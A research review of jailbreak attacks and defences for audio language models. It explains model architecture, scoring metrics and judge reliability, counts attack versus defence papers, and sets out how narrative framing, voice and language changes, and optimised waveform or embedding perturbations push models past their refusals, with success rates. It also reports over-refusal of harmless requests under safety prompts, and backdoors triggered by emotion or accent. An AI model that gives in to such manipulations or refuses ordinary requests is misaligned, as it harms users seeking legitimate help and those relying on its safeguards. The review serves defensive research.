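# Attack and Defence Research on Audio Language Models, and What Layered Defence Would Require

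## Audio language models and how their safety is measured

A large audio language model receives encoded sound, not only a transcript, and reasons over it to answer in text or speech. It can respond to a speaker's tone, a second voice in the room or a piece of music as well as to words. Developers train these models, like text-only chatbots, to refuse to help cause harm, but a model that refuses a typed request may answer the same request when someone speaks it in a particular way.

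*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how a speaker's emotion affects the safety of a model's answers. The study took the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used text collection, and used a speech synthesiser to read each one in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities, keeping the words and the speaker the same. MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 1.15% of the typed requests (6 of 520), 3.27% of the neutral recordings and 16.92% of the strongly angry ones (88 of 520). The emotion that led to the most unsafe answers differed between models, and Qwen2.5-Omni was slightly safer with speech than with text.

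Safety training can still work when a request is spoken. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight model variants matched text and audio, and found that refusal of openly harmful requests carried over to speech with little loss. Gemini-3-Pro refused more often on clean audio (92.1%) than on English text (82.5%). The large failures came when the words were harmless and only the sound signalled a risk. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly every time a child's voice asked for something suitable only for an adult, such as how to use a power drill. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) also found that the effect of audio varied by model, as Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text. An account of audio safety therefore needs to explain which changes to the sound make models stop refusing, and which protections restore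 refusal without turning away ordinary users.

### From sound wave to answer

Most large audio language models have an audio encoder, a projector and a language model backbone, according to *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). A clip from the emotion experiment, where recordings averaged 7.34 seconds, is a convenient example to follow through these three parts.

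A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings. At 16,000 readings a second, the rate used by the early system *Qwen-Audio* (2023), the clip holds about 117,000 numbers. Preprocessing turns them into a spectrogram, a grid that records how much energy the sound has in each band of pitch during each short interval. *Voxtral* (2025) uses an encoder based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. Its grid has 128 bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, so the clip fills about 734 columns. The encoder, a neural network, halves that number and produces 50 vectors a second. Each vector is a list of numbers that summarises one moment of sound, taking into account the sound around it. The clip is now about 367 vectors, not counting the padding that Whisper adds to bring short clips up to 30 seconds.

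The backbone cannot use these vectors directly, because it was trained on vectors that represent fragments of words. The projector maps the audio vectors into that input space and often shortens the sequence. According to *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), each vector in Qwen2-Audio covers roughly 40 milliseconds, which leaves about 184 for the clip. Newer encoders do more of the shortening themselves. The one in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) produces 12.5 vectors a second (about 92 for the clip), and the one in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces 6.25 (about 46). The typed version of the same request averages 12 words.

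A backbone can perform better when it receives less detail. With an encoder that produces 50 vectors a second, *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) reports a score of 66.30 on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, when the projector reduced the stream to 12.5 vectors a second, and 46.10 when it reduced the stream to 25. Designers therefore choose how much of the sound to discard, and their choices vary. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) notes that some models compress away acoustic detail or speaker information, while others pass the encoder's output through almost unchanged. Anger in a speaker's voice may therefore be much harder for some backbones to detect than for others.

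Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, put the whole chain into symbols. Call the sound $a$, the accompanying text $t$, the encoder $\mathcal{E}$, the projector $\mathcal{P}$ and the backbone $\mathcal{M}$. The projected sound is $\tilde{e}_a = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{E}(a))$, the embedded text is $e_t$, and the backbone writes an answer $Y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

$$\Pr(Y \mid a, t) = \prod_{i} \Pr(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \tilde{e}_a, e_t; \mathcal{M})$$

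Each token depends on the tokens already written, the projected sound and the text. The model refuses when tokens such as "I cannot assist" are the likely ones. Anything that changes $\tilde{e}_a$ can in principle change those probabilities, even if a listener would transcribe the same words.

In older voice systems, a speech recogniser transcribed the audio and a text model read the transcript. Transcription removes most of the speaker's tone and the background sound, and it gives the operator text to check with ordinary text filters. A model that takes in sound directly need not produce a transcript. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which compares attacks and defences, observes that spoken versions of known text attacks work particularly well when the system exposes no transcript for inspection.

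The vectors described so far are continuous, so each number in them can take any value. Some models use discrete audio tokens instead. A tokenizer replaces each slice of sound with the number of an entry in a fixed list, the codebook, much as a text model replaces a word fragment with its number in a vocabulary. BigCodec, one of the tokenizers compared in *MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer* (2026), has a codebook of 8,192 entries and emits 80 tokens a second. A model can also use both forms, as *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) does. Luo and colleagues argue that discrete tokens risk losing acoustic cues that matter for safety, while continuous vectors keep the cues but give an attacker more to exploit. This is plausible, but they do not support it with measurements. Using discrete tokens also does not by itself prevent attacks, since the taxonomy by Feng and colleagues includes one that searches over the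 tokens directly.

### Refusals learned from text

Most audio language models start from a text model that already refuses harmful requests. Their builders attach an encoder and a projector to this backbone and train the combination to understand sound. Roh and colleagues describe the refusal of spoken requests as inherited from the backbone's text training and never reinforced with safety data in audio. Before any further training, the three open models they studied gave harmful answers to between 0.19% and 7.69% of the AdvBench requests read aloud, so refusal does carry over to speech. They worry that it is fragile, because the backbone must recognise a harmful request in vectors unlike those on which it learned to refuse.

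### Attacks and what the attacker knows

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. An attacker can jailbreak an audio model by changing the words, the manner of speaking, the waveform or the encoded representation.

Researchers classify attackers first by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. Anyone who downloads an open model has white-box access to it.

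An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, but does not necessarily require access to the model's internals. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of AI agents that browse the web, the adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to weights or gradients and can query the defended agent for at most ten rounds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) traces the practice of giving attackers this knowledge to a nineteenth-century principle of cryptography: if the attacker knows the design, the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), following earlier work by Carlini and colleagues, holds that testing a defence only against attacks that predate it establishes nothing.

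### Two rates, and a third with the same initials

The comparison by Feng and colleagues defines the two basic measures. Take $n$ harmful requests, let $\tilde{x}_i$ be the $i$-th request after the attacker has altered it, and let $E$ equal 1 if a judge labels the model's answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\tilde{x}_i, M(\tilde{x}_i))$$

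where $M(\tilde{x}_i)$ is the answer. For $m$ harmless requests $x_j$, with answers $o_j$ from the defended system, let $R$ equal 1 if the system refuses:

$$\text{benign refusal rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R(x_j, o_j)$$

Lower is better for both the attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmless requests. The second measure is necessary because a system that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal.

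Lin and colleagues combine refusals of both kinds into one figure, the balanced refusal rate, for which higher is better:

$$\text{balanced refusal rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{share of harmful refused} + (1 - \text{share of harmless refused})\right]$$

An invented example with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests shows how the three behave when a developer adds a strict filter.

| | Without filter | With filter |
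|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: unsafe answer | 30 | 8 |
| Harmful requests: refused | 60 | 85 |
| Harmful requests: neither (off-topic or useless answer) | 10 | 7 |
| Harmless requests: refused | 10 | 35 |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 8% |
| Benign refusal rate | 10% | 35% |
| Balanced refusal rate | 75% | 75% |

The filter stops most of the attacks but turns away more than three times as many ordinary users as the model does without it, leaving the balanced rate unchanged. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 50% on this measure, so it is useful only when reported with the separate rates for attacks and ordinary users.

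Both papers abbreviate their measure to BRR, but a BRR of 70% would be very poor as a benign refusal rate and respectable as a balanced refusal rate. Lin and colleagues report a balanced rate of 70.2% for the undefended Qwen2-Audio, which refused 62.0% of harmful requests and 21.6% of harmless ones.

That 21.6% also depends on which harmless requests they chose. They had a language model rewrite each harmful request into a legitimate one with similar wording, so that a question about faking a bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. On AirBench, a general audio benchmark, the same model refused only 1.23%. Refusal rates also depend on the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator). *AOR-Bench* (2026) found that a prompt stressing safety generally raised them considerably, while one stressing helpfulness tended to lower them.

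### The judge decides the score

Each test produces hundreds of answers, so researchers usually automate the decision about whether an answer is unsafe. The simplest method searches the answer for phrases such as "I am sorry" and counts everything else as a successful attack. Another asks a second language model to judge the answer. Feng and colleagues used both in the emotion experiment. For SALMONN 7B with neutral speech, phrase matching counted 82.69% of the answers as unsafe, while GPT-4o counted 34.23% of the same answers as unsafe. A reply that misunderstands the question contains no apology, so phrase matching counts it as a successful attack.

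Research on text models shows how much an attack's measured success can depend on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that put requests into languages with little training data, which scored 96.0% by keyword and 2.7% by a language-model judge. Language-model judges also disagree with one another. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reported success rates from 6% to 88% for a single attack depending on the judging model, although the judge also helped to steer each run, so scoring alone doesn't explain the spread. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked automated judges against human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the unsafe answers but also flagged some safe ones, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the unsafe answers.

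The error varies, so it can distort comparisons between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a case in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, which reverses the order of the two models.

The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 answers to each unchanged request and found a 50% success rate even with their stricter judge. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only when the requests, the judge and the number of permitted attempts match, and in the audio literature they seldom do.

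### Where a protection can sit

Defence-in-depth means using several protections so that an attack must get past all of them. It helps to the extent that the protections miss different attacks, since two filters that miss mostly the same attacks stop little more than one filter would. Luo and colleagues judge research on attacks against audio language models to be well ahead of research on defences, and they recommend defence-in-depth for these models.

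The path of the spoken request offers six places for a protection.

| Place | What the protection does | What the defender must control |
|---|---|---|
| Before the encoder | Cleans or alters the waveform or spectrogram | The incoming sound |
| At the entrance, beside the model | A guard model (a separate classifier) screens the sound or a transcript and can block it | The incoming request |
| In the backbone's text input | A safety prompt tells the model what to refuse | The system prompt |
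| Inside the backbone as it answers | Shifts activations, the vectors computed at each layer, toward refusal | The running model's internals |
| In the weights, before release | Further training teaches the model to refuse harmful audio | The weights and training data |
| After the backbone | A filter checks the finished answer | The outgoing answer |

A company that rents a model through another firm's interface can usually defend it only by screening or cleaning the audio before sending it, changing the prompt, and filtering the finished answer. Only the model's developer or someone running an open model can change its activations or weights.

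## How far attack research outnumbers defence research, and why

Luo and colleagues describe a "stark asymmetry" between attack and defence research on audio language models. They list attack research on manipulated sound, jailbreaks, backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training), privacy leakage and bias. The defence research they find mostly reacts to known attacks and concentrates on jailbreaks, with little on backdoors, bias or privacy.

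The list somewhat overstates the contrast. It includes bias, which doesn't require an attacker. The study Luo and colleagues cite for it found that models' clinical decisions depended partly on cues such as how old a patient sounded. Luo and colleagues also discuss only three jailbreak defences by name, whereas Feng and colleagues discuss 13 defences that apply to audio. Counting papers gives a better measure of the imbalance.

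### Counts across AI security

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted attack and defence papers across AI security as a whole. Zhang took 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are long reviews that organise an established area of security research, and labelled each work they cited by its main contribution. Papers that found, demonstrated or improved a way to exploit a weakness counted as attacks, and those that prevented, detected or reduced such exploitation counted as defences. Zhang excluded surveys, benchmarks and papers with no dominant contribution. With duplicates removed, the reviews cited 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

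That ratio depends heavily on which reviews are pooled. One of the 16 covers black-box attacks and cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another covers certified robustness, meaning methods that prove a model's output cannot change under small alterations to the input, and cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. All 16 rows of Zhang's table, with duplicates left in, add up to 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers. Leaving out the black-box review changes the totals to 615 and 558, which is close to parity, while leaving out the certified robustness review instead changes them to 768 and 401, which is nearly two to one. Zhang explains that the most attack-heavy reviews each cover a class of attack, while the defence-heavy ones tend to cover a protective method. The pooled figure therefore partly reflects which topics people chose to review.

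In 12 of the 16 rows, the review covers more attack papers than defence papers, and the median row has about 1.8 attack papers for each defence paper.

Zhang also counted papers in a second group of surveys, on subjects from deepfakes to model stealing, and reports a mean of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper across the 15 surveys with a usable ratio. Averaging ratios exaggerates an imbalance. If one survey cites five attacks per defence and another cites five defences per attack, the two balance, but their mean ratio is 2.6. Zhang's mean also leaves out a survey of machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), although the table lists 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers for it. The median for the second group is 1.8 with or without that survey. Both groups, though counted differently, suggest roughly 1.8 attack papers per defence paper.

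These counts cover only the papers that reviewers cite, as Zhang makes clear, but the balance between attack and defence differs widely between research communities. Security venues account for 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defence papers (2.10 to 1), while AI venues account for 332 and 297 (1.12 to 1). At USENIX Security the ratio is 3.50. Four leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) each contribute slightly more defence papers than attack papers, but at computer vision conferences the ratio ranges from 4.64 at CVPR to 17 at ECCV. Zhang takes this as a sign that communities reward different kinds of work. The explanation is reasonable, but published papers alone cannot show whether reviewers prefer attacks or researchers submit more of them.

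### A count for audio language models

Two of the reviews in Zhang's tables cover older audio systems. A 2021 review of speech recognition and speaker identification cites 39 attack papers and 20 defence papers. A 2022 survey of speaker recognition, the task of identifying who is talking, cites 29 attack papers and 16 defence papers.

A rough count from the attack and defence sections of the survey by Feng and colleagues gives 29 attack papers and 13 defence papers on audio language models, or 2.2 to 1. The count includes each distinct work that they describe as attacking or defending a model that takes audio and generates language, or as screening that model's input. It excludes work on text or images alone, an attack on a plain speech recogniser, and papers they cite only for a model or a training technique. Three works contain both an attack and a defence, so they are counted as both.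 Counting them only as defences lowers the ratio to 2.0, and counting them only as attacks raises it to 2.9.

| Papers counted | Attack | Defence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security, 16 reviews, duplicates removed (Zhang) | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| The same reviews, duplicates included | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
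| Speech recognition and speaker identification, one review | 39 | 20 | 1.95 |
| Speaker recognition, one survey | 29 | 16 | 1.81 |
| Audio language models, from the survey by Feng and colleagues | 29 | 13 | 2.23 |

Attack papers on audio language models outnumber defence papers, but the imbalance is not unusual. Two more defence papers would bring the ratio level with the one for speech recognition. The survey omits some defence papers, such as OmniSteer, which presents an early 2026 defence for models that combine several kinds of input. It probably omits some attack papers too.

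The 13 defence papers are also split among four approaches. Four propose guard models, three propose altering the incoming sound, three propose changing the model's activations, and three propose retraining it. By contrast, 11 attack papers share one approach, optimising small changes to the waveform against a model. A defender choosing among methods therefore has only three or four papers on each, and few independent attempts to repeat their results.

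Luo and colleagues' claim is best supported for threats other than jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues describe two of the 29 attack papers as showing that emotion or accent can trigger a backdoor, but they describe none of the 13 defence papers as protecting against backdoors. Their survey is about jailbreaks, so they say little about privacy or bias.

### Why attack papers are easier to produce

Luo and colleagues argue that the imbalance comes from difficulties inherent to audio and is not only a delay in defence research. The main difficulty, they say, is that sound is continuous, so defenders have no clear boundary between safe and unsafe signals. This may well make audio harder to defend, but it cannot fully explain the difference in the number of papers, because research on text models shows a similar imbalance. The four surveys of text language models in Zhang's table together cite 156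 attack papers and 86 defence papers, which is again 1.8 to 1. Causes common to several fields must account for much of the difference.

Zhang particularly emphasises that defences face a higher standard of proof. An attack paper needs only one convincing demonstration that some input can break some model, but reviewers expect a defence to work across several models and datasets, against attackers who adapt to it, and without making the model slow or unhelpful.

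The scoring of attacks makes the defender's task harder still. One of the attacks in *JALMBench*, by Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks for audio language models, uses 40 persuasive rewordings of each harmful request and succeeds if any of them draws an unsafe answer. Suppose a defence blocks 95% of single attempts, and suppose for simplicity that the attempts are independent. The attacker's chance of at least one success is then

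$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

If repeated attempts at a request were independent, a defence that blocks 95% of attempts would fail for 87% of requests under this kind of test, and one that blocks 99% would fail for a third. Real attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together, so the true figures would usually be lower, but a defence that does well against a single attempt can still do poorly against repeated ones.

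Attack researchers can also choose favourable conditions. Zhang's example is gradient inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from the updates that a device sends to a shared model. These attacks often work best when an update comes from a single training example. A defence also has to work for the larger batches that real devices use.

New models and interfaces constantly give researchers more systems to attack, and applying a known technique to one of them can be a publishable result. According to Luo and colleagues, the attack literature on audio has grown partly because attacks from images and text are easy to adapt. But adaptation doesn't always work. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) converted advanced text jailbreaks to speech and found an average success rate of 9.1% on models that process audio directly, compared with 42.7% on text models.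 They then developed an attack specifically for audio. Easy adaptation may explain many of the early papers, but it is a weaker explanation for the ones that optimise a waveform.

Publication incentives also widen the gap. A surprising failure in a trusted system makes a clear story, whereas a defence paper can report only that the defence stopped every attack tested, and a later attack can overturn that result. Defences can also interfere with one another, which gives careful researchers more side effects to check. One of the reviews that Zhang draws on found that a method that improves robustness may weaken privacy or security elsewhere. Zhang suggests that researchers have come to see attacks as discoveries about how models work and defences as temporary repairs.

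Cost is another reason attack research outnumbers defence research. University groups can copy a neural network by using off-the-shelf laboratory equipment to measure physical signals from the chip that runs it. Preventing this may require redesigning the hardware, which they can rarely afford.

Finally, companies have little reason to publish their protections, so the literature may contain fewer defences than are in use. Chen and colleagues' results on GPT-4o-Audio, a commercial model from OpenAI, fit this explanation. When the attacker controlled the whole request, recordings crafted on open models never succeeded against it, which they attribute to safety training and to filters on its input and output. Counting papers leaves out such filters. The filters did not stop every attack, since success rates ranged from 13% to 34% when the attacker only added sound after another person's request.

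No one knows how much each of these causes contributes. Zhang supports them with examples from the reviews but has no data on rejection rates or the resources needed to produce each kind of paper. However, the preferences of security conferences can explain little of the imbalance in audio, because only two of the 29 attack papers counted above list a security or dependability venue. The rest are preprints or papers from AI, language and speech conferences.

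### Whether the imbalance is a problem

An attack-heavy literature could be what a young field needs. Researchers have to know how a system fails before they can protect it, and a defence built too early may address the wrong threat. Attack research can also correct exaggerated fears. Zhang cites a review of gradient inversion that found some threats weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

Zhang replies that several areas are no longer young. Researchers have spent years cataloguing adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that cause errors) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data). Another attack in these areas may be worth less than a better defence. Zhang adds that the gap between attack and defence papers widened between 2017 and 2022, when it should have narrowed if early exploration were the cause. This second argument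 is weaker because it relies on the number of papers per year, and if attack and defence papers both double, the gap doubles while the ratio stays the same. The apparent narrowing after 2022 isn't evidence for either side, because reviews take time to write and cite few recent papers.

Until recently, there was a strong case for exploring threats to audio language models before developing defences. The oldest attacks in the count above date from 2024, but by May 2026 Feng and colleagues could sort the known attacks into four layers, from the spoken words to the encoded representation. Researchers now learn less from another example of optimised noise than they did from the first. Exploration remains more valuable for backdoors and privacy, where there is less research on both attack and defence.

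A different objection is that protection is lacking but more papers would not provide it. Many published defences do not reach users because they slow a system down, reduce its quality or require changes to hardware. On this view, the money should go to engineering and maintenance. Zhang concedes much of this and widens the proposal to include deployment, better benchmarks and ways for companies to share what they learn. The remaining disagreement is about defences that exist only inside companies, where outside researchers cannot test them or build on them.

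Evidence from audio suggests that deployment is only part of the difficulty. Operators of audio language models can add a safety prompt in minutes. When Feng and colleagues added such a prompt to ten open models, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 24.5% to 6.4%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 46.1%. Few operators would accept a product that refuses nearly half of harmless requests. The obstacle here is the quality of the defence, which better engineering around the same prompt would not fix.

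Zhang does not say which incentives would produce more defence research. The counts also don't show what the right ratio would be, because one good defence may be worth more than several attacks that exploit the same weakness.

### When defences for audio appeared

Two papers that first appeared in May 2025 reported that almost no defences existed. Peng and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored defences tailored to jailbreaks of audio language models. Chen and colleagues made a narrower claim, which covered only defences that act on the model itself and not filters or changes to the sound.

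The broader statement overlooks at least one earlier attempt. In 2024, SpeechGuard, by Peri and colleagues, tested whether random noise could disrupt an attacker's optimised changes to a recording. Still, a developer looking for a defence in early 2025 had little to choose from beyond noise, compression and methods borrowed from text.

Both papers tested the borrowed methods and found that they gave only partial protection. The best safety prompt that Peng and colleagues tested lowered the average attack success rate by 19.6 percentage points, and the best filter on the model's answers lowered it by 18.0. Chen and colleagues tested two text defences on Qwen2-Audio. Reminding the model to answer responsibly lowered the success rate of their basic attack from 83.6% to 54.8%, and showing it examples of refusals lowered the rate to 56.4%.

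Tailored defences followed quickly. Those that Feng and colleagues date to 2025 include training on adversarial audio, a method that replaces the activations most sensitive to an attack, and ALMGuard, which adds a protective signal to selected frequency bands. SARSteer, which steers activations toward refusal, appeared as a preprint in October 2025. VoiceShield, a small classifier for spoken requests, followed in March 2026.

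In *AEGIS* (September 2026), Liao, Chiu and colleagues could compare a new defence with four published ones (ALMGuard, SARSteer, OmniSteer and a training method that reshapes the model's internal representations), as well as with transcription and a safety prompt. Part of the gap between attack and defence research that looked lasting in 2025 was therefore a delay of about a year. Testing has improved more slowly. The comparison covers only one model, Qwen2-Audio, and they did not test adaptive attacks.

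## What attacks exploit and why audio is hard to defend

A defence can stop an attack only if it detects something that distinguishes the attack from an ordinary request. Feng and colleagues sort attacks on audio language models by what they alter: the meaning of the request, the manner of speaking, the waveform, or the embedding (the vectors or tokens that represent the sound inside the model).

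The tests covered changes to meaning, manner and waveform on ten undefended open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The models received 100 harmful requests as synthetic speech, with no text version. A language model judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with human annotators' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

| What the attacker changes | Recordings per request | Attack success rate | Seconds per request | Seconds per success |
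|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (direct request) | 1 | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Meaning: known jailbreak wording | 1 | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Meaning: request placed among harmless ones | 1 | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Meaning: narrative framing | 1 | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Manner of speaking, repeated sampling | 20 | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |
| Waveform, repeated sampling | 20 | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |

The times include preparing the recordings, running the model and judging the answers. The last column divides the time by the success rate, which gives the average time an attacker would need to get an unsafe answer to any of the requests. By that measure, narrative framing, which wraps the request in a role-play, is the fastest attack. Asking directly comes second because each attempt is quick. An attacker who needs one particular answer will care more about the success rate, and may well accept a wait of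 75 seconds.

The two sampling attacks had 20 attempts at each request, while the others had one. The extra attempts also give the judge more chances to mislabel a safe answer. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers at random, about 18% of requests that received only safe answers would count as successes. The table therefore doesn't show that a change of voice is more dangerous than a change of wording.

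JALMBench, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, tests ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini-2.0-Flash. It applies eight attacks to 246 harmful requests drawn from four text collections. Four of the attacks were first developed for text and four were designed for audio. The resulting 245,355 audio samples total more than 1,000 hours. GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 (safest) to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as a successful attack.

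In this benchmark, 40 persuasive rewordings read aloud succeeded for 90.4% of the requests, and 600 edited recordings of the original wording succeeded for 88.9%. Changing the words thus worked at least as well as changing the sound, with far fewer attempts. Peng and colleagues also found that success rates of around 40% took about 10 seconds per request, while rates above 60% typically took at least 100 seconds. They call the longer time impractical, but 100 seconds is not long for someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question.

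### Changing the words

An attacker who changes the meaning of a request can leave the voice sounding ordinary. Feng and colleagues' rewritten requests averaged about 25 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for the direct ones, but they would sound normal to a listener. A defence has to work out what the speaker is asking for once the story or surrounding chatter is removed. An accurate transcript contains everything the defence needs, so the problem is the same as for typed jailbreaks.

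The ten models differed greatly under narrative framing. Voxtral-Small gave unsafe answers to 86% of the requests. Audio Flamingo 3 did so for only 5%, down from 22% when the requests were made directly. Audio Flamingo 3's rate may have fallen because it follows long spoken instructions poorly. If so, the low figure is weak evidence that the model is safe, and a version that followed such instructions better could be easier to attack.

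Models also detect some harms more readily than others. Across the models and attacks in JALMBench, a request for a hateful political speech succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 67% for a fake news article that could cause panic.

The most successful attack in JALMBench, AdvWave, also belongs in this group, although Peng and colleagues class it as an attack that originates in audio and cite it as evidence of weakness to signal manipulation. AdvWave has two versions. One uses a language model to reword the request over up to 30 rounds and then reads the result aloud, and this version produced the headline figure of 96.2%. The other uses the target model's gradients to optimise the sound itself. On the three models where Peng and colleagues ran both, rewording succeeded for 93.3% of requests on average and optimised sound for 81.2%. Rewording needed no access to the weights, and when it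 succeeded it took 4.3 rounds on average, compared with 57.7 attempts for the attack that edits recordings without changing the words.

### Changing the voice

The same request can be spoken with a different accent, emotion or speaking rate, or by someone of a different age or gender. The search by Feng and colleagues varied all of these and also machine-translated the requests into other languages. Only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English, and 100 of those were the unaltered requests. The 45.8% figure therefore measures the combined effect of translation and voice, so the effect of voice alone is unknown.

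Peng and colleagues tested changes of voice and language one at a time, and most made little difference. The average success rate was 22.1% with the default synthetic voice. It stayed between 21.5% and 24.5% when they changed the accent, the gender or the speech synthesiser, or had six people record the requests. The similar result for human speakers is reassuring because the field relies heavily on synthetic speech. Changing the language had a larger effect, lowering the average in each of nine other languages to between 6.5% (Russian) and 18.9% (Chinese).

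The search succeeded despite these averages because they hide large exceptions. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the English requests and 27.2% of the Portuguese ones. For VITA-1.5, the rates were 14.6% in English and 31.7% in Chinese. An attacker who tries many combinations needs only one that works on the target model, while an average includes all the combinations that failed. Feng and colleagues found successes spread across many languages, accents and emotions, with no single weak spot that a developer could repair. Random variation in the models' answers doesn't explain the gains, because each model always chose its most probable next token and would have given the same answer to the same recording.

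A single change can sometimes matter a good deal, as in the emotion experiment described earlier, where strong anger made one model much less safe. Even so, a defence cannot treat anger, a foreign accent or an elderly voice as a sign of attack, because ordinary users have all of these. It has to recognise the same harmful request in every voice and language and refuse it each time. This is hard, and the guard model that Feng and colleagues tried barely changed the result of the search (44.1% with the guard, 45.8% without).

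### Changing the signal or the embedding

Some attacks apply ordinary audio processing, such as a change of pitch, added noise, echo or compression. The words remain recognisable. When Feng and colleagues checked a sample of the edited recordings, a speech recogniser got about 2% of the words wrong on average. One of the 20 recordings for each request was the unedited original, so the attack's success rate includes the 7.1% achieved by the direct request, and editing adds about 15 percentage points.

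A few models account for much of that increase. Audio Flamingo 3 went from 22% to 62% and MOSS-Audio-8B from 7% to 34%, while Qwen3-Omni went from 0% to 1%. Some models can therefore resist a modest amount of editing, but they may not resist a longer search. In JALMBench, GPT-4o-Audio gave an unsafe answer to 5.7% of requests when the attacker had 18 simple edits to try, and to 65.4% when the attacker had 600, which were also more complex. The figures for Gemini-2.0-Flash were 9.3% and 97.6%. The increase could come from the extra attempts, the different kind of editing, or both.

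A filter that blocked noisy or compressed recordings would also block people calling from a train. A defence would need to detect that the model's response to a request has changed although the words have not, and it can't do that from the recording alone.

Other attackers optimise the waveform against a particular model. They compute many small adjustments that together push the model toward an unsafe answer, and these may sound like faint noise or be inaudible. A transcript is little help in detecting this, because the spoken words can be harmless.

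Attacks on the internal embedding target a later stage of processing. Feng and colleagues review two but test none. One searches over SpeechGPT's discrete speech tokens and converts the tokens it finds into sound. The other learns a single change to the encoder's output that steers the model toward the attacker's chosen answer across many different recordings. It requires access only to the encoder, and developers often reuse public encoders. Four of the ten open models in JALMBench use a version of Whisper, so an attacker could study a large part of each without seeing the rest.

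*SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models that take in audio, video and text, altering only the audio. Attacks aimed at the encoder's representation succeeded up to 96% of the time. Success meant making the model fail at its task, so the figure isn't comparable with a jailbreak rate. The attacks transferred poorly to models with a different architecture or encoder, which helps developers who keep their encoder private. A defence against these attacks would have to examine the vectors that reach the backbone and recognise values that natural sound rarely produces.

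### What continuous input explains

Luo and colleagues attribute the shortage of defences mainly to the continuity of sound. They argue that because sound is continuous, an attacker can change the model's internal representation while a listener hears the same words.

Ten seconds of sound at 16,000 readings a second gives the attacker $n = 160{,}000$ values to adjust. Suppose that each reading may move by at most a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, and that moving any one of them changes the model's tendency to refuse by $g$ per unit of movement, some upward and some downward. An attacker who knows the gradients can move every reading in the harmful direction, so that all the effects add up. With random noise of the same size, most of the effects cancel:

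$$\Delta_{\text{optimised}} = n\,\varepsilon g \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{random}} \approx \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon g$$

The optimised change is $\sqrt{160{,}000} = 400$ times as effective as the noise. Real models are not linear, so the exact number does not carry over to them. But the calculation explains how a sound too faint to notice can change an answer when random noise of equal loudness does almost nothing.

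Text gives the attacker less room for this. Nobody can change a word by a thousandth, so an attacker who optimises a typed prompt has to replace whole tokens, and the result is often a string of nonsense. A defender can detect nonsense with a perplexity check, which uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

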